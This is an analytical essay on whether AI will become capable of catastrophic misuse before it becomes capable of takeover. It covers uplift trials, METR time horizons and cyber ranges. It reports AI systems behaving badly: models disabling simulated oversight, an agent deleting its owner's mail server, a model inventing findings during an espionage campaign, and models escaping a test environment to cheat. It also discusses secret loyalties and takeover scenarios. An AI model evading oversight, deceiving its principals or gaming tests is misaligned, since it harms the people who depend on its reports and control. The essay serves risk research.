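A fair comparison of the AI capability needed for misuse and for misalignment has to hold the size of the harm fixed. Permanent loss of human control is worse than an attack that kills a hundred thousand people, so it is not surprising that the attack needs less capable AI. Comparing a misaligned agent that wrecks one company's files with a person who uses AI to exterminate humanity would give the opposite order. Misuse alone covers a wide range of capabilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts weapons that AI might improve into near-term ones (biological weapons and cyberattacks), intermediate ones such as autonomous drones, and long-term ones such as nanoweapons and weapons in orbit.

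For damage to a single organisation, there is no good reason to think that misuse comes first. A criminal needs a model that is fairly good at hacking, and has to get past its safeguards. A misaligned agent that already has the passwords may need less skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal at all costs have already disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. Amodei expects that destructive behaviour by AI systems would threaten individual people first and humanity only later, if ever.

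The usual order, with misuse before misalignment, holds up best for attacks that kill thousands or millions of people. The person misusing the AI contributes a lot, the harm doesn't have to last, and a misaligned system with the same aim would have to do or arrange everything itself. The main exception is a system that already controls something dangerous. According to a passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. If people gave an AI system that kind of access, the access would matter far more than the system's abilities.

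A misaligned system might also do enormous damage without being able to take over. Kaj Sotala (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which is less than world domination requires. He worries about a system that acts too early and launches a plan that kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. A system might also turn on its creators for a lesser goal, such as more autonomy. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect few such attempts from weak systems. The less capable a system is, the harder it would be for it to gain and keep power, and the more reason it has to cooperate with people. That incentive prevents an attempt only if the system judges its chances correctly, and a system that acts too early has misjudged them.

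The capability needed for misuse or takeover also depends on the defences against each. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* points out that the minimum capability needed to undermine human control rises as oversight and safeguards improve. Likewise, how much biological capability would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against disease. A society that guarded its laboratories and vaccinated quickly, but left its AI agents unsupervised, could reverse the order even for mass killing.

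When the catastrophe is permanent control of the world, an AI takeover should be compared with a person using AI to seize power. How much that person contributes depends almost entirely on who they are. The ruler of a large state already has an army, a treasury and officials who follow orders, all of which a misaligned AI would have to acquire for itself. An ordinary citizen has none of these and would need AI that could practically take over alone. Seizing power with AI therefore requires less capability than an AI takeover, but only for a handful of people.

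Extinction is where the argument from lower requirements comes closest to failing. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes how his team looked for ways in which AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team found routes through disease and through potent greenhouse gases that it could not rule out, though both would be immensely difficult. It concluded that an AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

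- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it

A person can supply the objective, which matters because extinction is implausible in all three scenarios unless some actor intends it, according to the team's report as quoted in The Sociable, an online magazine. A person can also help with access, persuasion and secrecy. But nobody can supply the last item, because killing the survivors means continuing after society has collapsed and the attackers are dead or isolated. In the notation above, every person's pᵢ is far below rᵢ for that ability, so the model has to meet the requirement alone. A takeover may not include this requirement, since a system in control could keep people working for it. Extinction through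 misuse could therefore need more capable AI than takeover does.

The last requirement might not apply if the weapon itself carried out the follow-up. Amodei discusses mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which in the worst case could spread unchecked and crowd out all other life on Earth. Whoever released them would not need to survive. But he thinks only AI far more capable than today's could speed up their creation much. The commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* expected deliberate and accidental failure to come extremely close together. So that seems roughly right for extinction, but probably wrong for an attack that kills a million people.

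## Cases that are both misuse and misalignment

Comparing the capability needed for misuse with the capability needed for takeover only makes sense if people can tell the two apart. Richard Ngo argued in October 2024 that people should mostly stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. He made the argument in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that draws on research he did at OpenAI. He remarked that the other speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are but all had misuse and misalignment on their lists.

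His reason is that AI systems are turning from tools into agents. Someone who misuses a tool directs it at every step, but an agent sent to do harm acts much like a misaligned one. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network, copies itself to other machines and hides from the people looking for it. Investigators who see only the break-in could find it very hard to tell whether a criminal sent the agent or nobody did.

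Ngo adds that much of the technical work on misuse and misalignment is the same. A company can use many of the same tools to monitor what its users ask for and what its AI systems do. Testers looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model to change its behaviour, have to find the rare inputs that make the model act completely differently. Testers have to do the same to find the situation in which a model that has been faking good behaviour would stop.

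He thinks who is involved matters more for governance. Fear of terrorists with biological weapons is a reason to oppose open-weight models. But a state's weapons programme will have good AI whatever anyone publishes, and open models might help the defenders. He suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He says we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

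Ngo's argument is persuasive about what happens once an agent is loose. But he makes an exception for "the very first bit", where the goal comes from, and the claim that misuse comes first depends on that bit. If plenty of criminals are willing to release agents and no agent yet gets loose on its own, all the early catastrophes will be misuse, even if they look like misalignment from outside. The coalitions he describes also have to want power, so a loner who only wants to kill people doesn't fit very well. Mass killing is where the case for misuse coming first is strongest.

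People without special training seem to draw the boundary between misuse and misalignment in roughly the usual place, at least in easy cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user 51 and the AI 80. The ratings did not change significantly when the AI chose the goal as well. None of the stories covered the case Ngo has in mind, in which a malicious user leaves the method to the AI.

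### Four mixed cases

Mixed cases are common. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

Sorting these cases requires clarifying the definition of misalignment, which covers a system that knowingly acts against what its developer or user intended. The developer and user may want opposite things. A model asked to help with a crime must go against either its user, by refusing, or its developer, by helping. If going against either one counted as misalignment, almost every successful misuse of a company's model would also be misalignment. Refusal clearly shouldn't count, since *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes it as a frequent result of alignment training. The sensible reading is that a system is misaligned when it knowingly does harm that the person instructing it did not ask for.

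One such case is an agent that exceeds a criminal's instructions. The criminal tells it to lock up one hospital's records for ransom, and it also takes down the region's ambulance service because it works out that the hospital will then pay faster. The attack on the hospital is misuse, but the attack on the ambulance service is misalignment if the agent knew the criminal didn't want it, or a mistake if the agent misunderstood him. If he had told it to do whatever it takes, both attacks would be misuse. The classification therefore depends on the wording of the prompt, which investigators may never see.

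It can be unclear whose instructions count. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge. The paper argues that responsibility becomes hard to assign when it is spread over owners, users and designers.

The criminal's agent complicates the claim that catastrophic misuse will come before catastrophic misalignment. If the criminal wanted only a profitable crime, any catastrophe comes from what the agent did beyond his request. But he has already got the agent past its safeguards, paid for its computers and given it a hospital as a target. With that much help, a misaligned agent may need no more capability than misuse requires.

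A model that someone has secretly trained to serve one person is a case of both misuse and misalignment. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed loyalty that somebody caused on purpose and that advances a particular actor's interests. The person behind it is deliberately using AI to cause harm, and the model knowingly works against the users who instruct it.

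The claim that misuse comes first looks doubtful for secretly loyal AIs. A model that hides whom it serves and waits for the right time to act needs many of the abilities that a misaligned model would need for a takeover. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* predicts that an attacker would most likely have an automated AI researcher do the training, which also requires advanced AI. So the dangerous version probably arrives late, although cruder ones are already possible. According to Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that audits of their outward behaviour miss.

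A case involving a reckless operator is easier to classify. Suppose a company removes an agent's safeguards because they slow it down, and the agent then knowingly does serious damage. This is misalignment because the company didn't want the damage, however badly it behaved. Many people will find that classification too lenient on the company. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. The post argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

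Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives the example of Bob, a businessman who buys an AI system that will save his company, though he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. Grace says the resulting disaster requires both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI. Under the definitions used here, Bob isn't a misuser, because he accepts the harm but doesn't intend it. It also isn't clear that the systems are misaligned if every customer gets what he asked for. Shah and colleagues have a separate category, structural risk, for harm that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented.

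Recklessness may weaken the claimed order more than any other mixed case does. Takeover is supposed to need more capable AI than misuse does, partly because people will resist it, but a reckless operator removes some of that resistance in advance. Far more people would cut corners for money than want to kill millions.

The last case is a misaligned system that recruits human helpers. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gets a malicious person to help it steal its own trained parameters, which they call a combination of misuse and misalignment. Helpers need not be malicious, or even know what they are helping with. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people through online labour platforms. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. The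 case is pure misalignment if the helpers don't know about the harm, but if they know about it and want it, they are also misusing AI, even though the idea was not theirs.

AI systems hiring people is a weaker objection to the claimed order than recklessness is. Hired helpers can do the physical work, but the system would still have to maintain secrecy and lasting control itself. Tasks like buying a Pepsi are also far from what a takeover would require, and Krook notes that some users call RentAHuman a scam.

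### Obedience and misuse

The two risks may also trade off against each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define AGI as a system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, and assume that it could dominate humanity. Such a system may take power if its goals differ from its designers', because power is useful for almost any goal. If it does what people tell it, whoever gives the orders has that power instead.

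Simon Friederich argued that this follows from the meaning of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that it depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it served the interests of every being that matters morally, its operators could not turn it against any of them.

It also matters whether alignment is static, meaning the system's goals match people's goals now but may not later, or dynamic, meaning its goals change as theirs do. A would-be dictator can revise his plan for years and a dynamically aligned system will follow. A statically aligned system may stop being useful to him, but it may also become misaligned.

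Whether alignment work increases misuse is therefore a question about actual methods. The table gives their reasoning on four of them.

| Method | What it does | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on ratings from people or another model | Makes the model more helpful to attackers too; training it to be harmless works against this |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest | Gives finer control, which can also make the model less honest |
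| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from outside | Lets whoever is in charge redirect the system to any goal |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs | Could stop attackers from talking a model out of its safeguards |

Anyone who can chat with a model can try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself. Publishing an open-weight model gives everyone all three kinds of access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness the most promising of the four for reducing the trade-off, but a perfectly robust system would be hard to correct if its goals were wrong from the start.

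They conclude that some influential alignment methods plausibly do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they call this "necessarily speculative" and don't measure it. They argue mainly that a system nobody can steer is of little use to anyone, including criminals. That is true, but developers will make their systems steerable anyway, because customers won't pay for systems that ignore instructions. The important question is how much alignment work beyond this adds to the risk. Teaching an already obedient model not to seek power for itself seems unlikely to help a terrorist much.

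The trade-off still affects the second half of the ordering claim, that misalignment eventually becomes the larger danger. If developers learn to make very capable systems obey, takeover risk falls while misuse risk remains, so misalignment may never become the larger danger. If they fail, takeover risk grows, and attackers can rely less on the same systems. The two risks are therefore probably not independent, and a forecast that treats them separately could be badly wrong about whether or when misalignment overtakes misuse.

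### How clean the boundary has to be

The claim about capability doesn't need a clear boundary between misuse and misalignment, because it depends on how much people contribute, knowingly or not. The reckless company and the hired helpers contribute something, though less than a determined attacker does, so their cases fall somewhere between the two.

Claims about dates and probabilities depend much more on where the boundary is drawn, because each catastrophe has to be counted under one risk or the other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first catastrophe is clearly misuse, a 15% chance that it is clearly misalignment and a 25% chance that it is mixed. Misuse is then more likely to come first, however one classifies the mixed cases. If the figures are 40%, 25% and 35%, the answer depends on how one classifies them. These numbers are invented, but the share of mixed cases will probably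 grow as AI agents do more of the work. The boundary would then be least clear around the time when misalignment is supposed to overtake misuse.

Shah and colleagues distinguished misuse from misalignment because the two risks call for different safeguards, and that is the best reason to keep the distinction. A developer can guard against misuse by restricting a model to vetted users, training it to refuse harmful requests, and keeping thieves from copying it. Vetting users does nothing about a misaligned system already running inside the company. To guard against that, the developer needs ways to check work that its own staff may not understand, and must limit what the system can access, as it would with an employee it didn't trust.

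Ngo is right that monitoring helps with both misuse and misalignment, and so does tracing an agent to its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) finds that investigators have to identify the source of a harmful agent whether its operator is malicious or careless. They should then handle the two cases differently, because a careless owner can switch the agent off once contacted, while contacting a malicious owner would give them a chance to hide the evidence.

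For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend using the safeguards for both risks. A company worried about secret loyalties would have to guard its training process against its own staff and also test the finished model as if it might be scheming. Knowing that a person is behind the loyalty makes the testing easier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* points out that the list of people a model might plausibly serve is limited, and that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can be used to check another's. Neither advantage applies to a model whose hidden goal arose by accident.

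## Measured growth in weapons-related help and in autonomous work

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much AI models know about biology that could be used in a weapon, and how much they help people who try to apply that knowledge. They have also measured the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone. These measurements bear on whether AI becomes capable enough for catastrophic misuse well before it becomes capable enough for takeover. In both areas, models do much better on tidy tests than in realistic work.

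### What the models know

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. They left out explicitly hazardous material, but the skills the test covers would also be useful to someone making a weapon. In the hardest version, a test-taker sees several statements and gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones.

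Human experts average 22.1% on the test, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model. Opus 4 beat that score, as did two other Claude models, one of them older. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate worrying models from harmless ones. Most public tests of this kind also became saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 and soon clearly exceeded them, although models still had some room to improve on the VCT at the time.

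The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on its own private questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. On open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience score 38%, and the best models do up to 60% better, which works out to about 61%. On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts score 44% and the best models score a little over 80%.

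These scores rank models against experts. They don't compare a person who has AI with a similar person who doesn't, so they don't measure uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) similarly treats the VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The report uses only the 107 of 279 questions that have no images, so its results aren't comparable with results on the full test.

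### What people manage with a model's help

A planning trial by Anthropic came closer to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
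|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

An earlier round with Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. The rise to 2.53 in one generation of models is fast, and the two results are about the closest anyone has come to a growth curve for help with weapons. But the groups were small, with margins of 11 to 13 points on each average, and every participant made critical errors.

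Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below 2.8, but Anthropic says the margin was too small to be reassuring, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. No model could have reached 5 on this test, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Since the ratio depends heavily on how badly people do without AI, the difference between the scores should be reported too. Here it is 38 points on a grading scale, which is not a 38-point rise in anyone's chance of making a weapon.

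Few other companies had tried anything similar. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked at seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

AISI found a larger effect in a different writing task, which asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used frontier models as for people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an increase of this size would, for example, raise a 20% success rate to 54%, or a 50% rate to 82%.

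### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work rather than writing. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave each person access to either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. There were 39 four-hour sessions, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

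Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome.

The detailed results look somewhat better for AI. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

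Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than 2.5. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at least a little is about 86%.

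The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. A moderate effect would still matter, because in the formula for yearly misuse risk, multiplying the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.4 raises the risk by 40% if the number of attempts stays the same.

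The trial leaves out some things that would make a real project harder, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together. It also used models from mid-2025, some of which were out of date before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Odds of 4.7 for writing a protocol and a factor of 1.4 for laboratory work can both be right because they measure different activities, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites both results and treats AISI's finding as evidence about writing, not production.

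Among other things, the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone makes it easier to learn how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean.

Beginners are also poor at using the information a model can provide, whereas the questions in tests like the VCT are written by experts, who use technical language and pick out the relevant details. The models' suggestions in the trial often included incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, so people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. AISI had seen the same weakness when it tested models alone. The models could retrieve pieces of genetic sequence but had trouble assembling a complete design in the right order.

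The overall success rate for a long procedure can also stay almost flat while people improve at its easier parts. Suppose AI raises success on one task from 55% to 69%, as it did with cells, but leaves a harder task at 10%. The share of people who finish both rises only from 5.5% to 6.9%, a change that a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss. If a later model also helped people solve the harder task, the combined rate could jump even if the model's test scores had hardly changed. This is perhaps the best reason not to assume that later results will follow a smooth trend from the trial.

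The evidence is not entirely consistent even about physical work. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the task of growing cells. AISI's result might arise because people who use the model more also work harder. AISI has also published much less about its studies than Hong and colleagues have about theirs.

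Trained people probably gain more from AI than beginners do. CSIS describes an experiment, reported in August 2026, in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. Because this took experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, it is weak evidence about what a lone beginner could do, but it is more relevant to a skilled group than a trial with undergraduates.

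### How METR measures autonomous work

The standard measure of autonomous work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation keeps up to date, describes how it gets the number:

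1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

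The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance on tasks of four hours, and about a 9% chance on a task of 167 hours, supposing the curve still holds so far out.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed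 on about a third and had mixed results on the others.

The table gives METR's values for some leading models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

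The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Its earlier set of tasks put GPT-5 at 137 minutes instead of 214, so any one figure could easily be off by half.

The trend is much clearer than any single value. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months or faster.

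### Doubling times and the ceiling

Estimates of the doubling time from much the same data vary. The original paper found seven months for the period since 2019 and suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, gets about three and a half months from the more recent models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results at 80% reliability, or four months with Mythos Preview included. A doubling time of seven months means about 3.3-fold growth a year, four months means 8-fold, and three and a half months means nearly 11-fold.

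Most of the disagreement is about which models to include. A long series gives more data but averages over a period when developers worked differently. A short series can depend on a few releases. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks were all software or research. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points.

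By spring 2026 the test had too few tasks that the models often failed. Such tasks are needed to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for the table. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set had measured human times, because paying an expert to spend days on a task that a test might use once is expensive.

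In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies on The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That would put the models well past the old ceiling, with no break in the trend.

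The update also included work that requires judgment, which the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has a quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice.

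Agents' results on real work are also lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for tasks inside OpenAI that agents finished without human intervention.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a benchmark horizon of a working week therefore has a less than even chance of completing half a day of real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the METR chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

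Fitting METR's type of curve to the four percentages, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four numbers are weak evidence, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed. But they suggest that Naam is right about reliable work and that growth in the 50% horizon is close to METR's trend. An AI system that has to avoid mistakes for months, as one attempting a takeover might, depends more on reliable work.

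### From 16 hours to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the time to reach a longer horizon is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target hours / 16)

Reaching a working month would take 3.4 more doublings, and reaching a working year would take 7.0. The dates in the table are counted from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

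| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 14 months, May 2027 | 24 months, March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months, July 2028 | 49 months, April 2030 |

With a four-month doubling time, the dates are nearly the same if the projection starts instead from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, when Astra came out. The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, each date comes one doubling time earlier.

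The doubling time could change. METR also spent about eleven weeks examining data inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that, by October, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. This partly supports the feedback loop in AI research that Shah and colleagues consider plausible. However, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment.

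Nobody knows of a time horizon, such as a working year, at which takeover becomes possible. METR's scale relies on timing people who complete a task, and nobody has ever taken over the world, so takeover has no human time to place on the scale. Historical conquests took thousands of people many years, but it isn't clear whether to count the years or the total hours of labour, which differ by a factor of thousands.

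A takeover also differs from the tasks in METR's set, which are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and involve nobody trying to stop the agent. But an AI system attempting a takeover could split the work among many copies of itself, so it might succeed with a shorter time horizon than a single copy would need to do the whole project.

AISI has more directly tested one part of this, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. They were better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI considers it unlikely that they would succeed in real conditions, and had seen none try it spontaneously.

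### Two scales without a common unit

AI now gives more help with weapons and does more autonomous work, but we can't say which has grown faster because they are measured differently. Uplift compares the success rates of two groups of people, while a time horizon is a number of hours. A time horizon can in principle keep doubling, but a ratio of success rates can't, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

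It would be more useful to compare how much each ability must still improve before it makes a catastrophe possible. This can be roughly estimated for biological weapons. Anthropic set its figures of 2.8 and 5 in advance, and a laboratory trial could in principle show novices completing the whole process with a harmless substitute. The existing trial suggests that novices using mid-2025 models were some way short of that. For takeover, there is no agreed threshold and no trial that could safely test one.

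The measurements also differ in quality. METR has tested dozens of models on the same kind of task for years, while the only large randomized laboratory trial lasted eight weeks and tested models that newer ones have replaced. If help with weapons had doubled since then, hardly any public evidence would show it. So the evidence that autonomous work is growing quickly is much stronger than the evidence about whether misuse of biology is still ahead of it.

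### Cyber operations

An AI agent that can break into a computer network could do so on a criminal's instructions or in pursuit of its own goals. Work in biology depends heavily on a person's manual skill and laboratory, but a model can do nearly all of a cyber operation through software. Results from tests of this ability are therefore evidence about both misuse and misaligned systems.

AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks too, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI isn't sure whether this is a new, faster trend. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks above eight hours on every attempt, with a fairly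 tight limit on how much text it could process.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* covered the first time a model finished it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In late 2025, models were still struggling with the early stages of the range described in AISI's trends report.

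These networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how well models would do against defended systems. A real attack provides some evidence about that.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main escalations and decided which stolen data to keep. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

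This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only the activity on its own service. If it is right, the attackers contributed a goal, an organisation and a little supervision, while the model contributed most of the skill. The gap between misuse and takeover was expected to narrow when skilled groups used agents, and here people had already handed over most of the work more than a year ago. People were still needed to catch findings that the agent had invented and treated as real.

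Ten months later, similar abilities caused damage without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. CSIS treats this as a case of dangerous ability combined with loss of control. Misuse came first in these two cases, but neither was close to a catastrophe. The models in July were also much more capable than the one GTG-1002 had used.

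In cyber operations, misuse and misalignment draw on the same skill, so which comes first depends mainly on motive and access. Many criminals and states already have the motive, which favours misuse coming first. Access can favour misalignment, because attackers who depend on open-weight models have to wait months for an ability that a misaligned system inside a developer's network would already have. AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released earlier in 2025.

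## What developers' safeguard decisions say about the order

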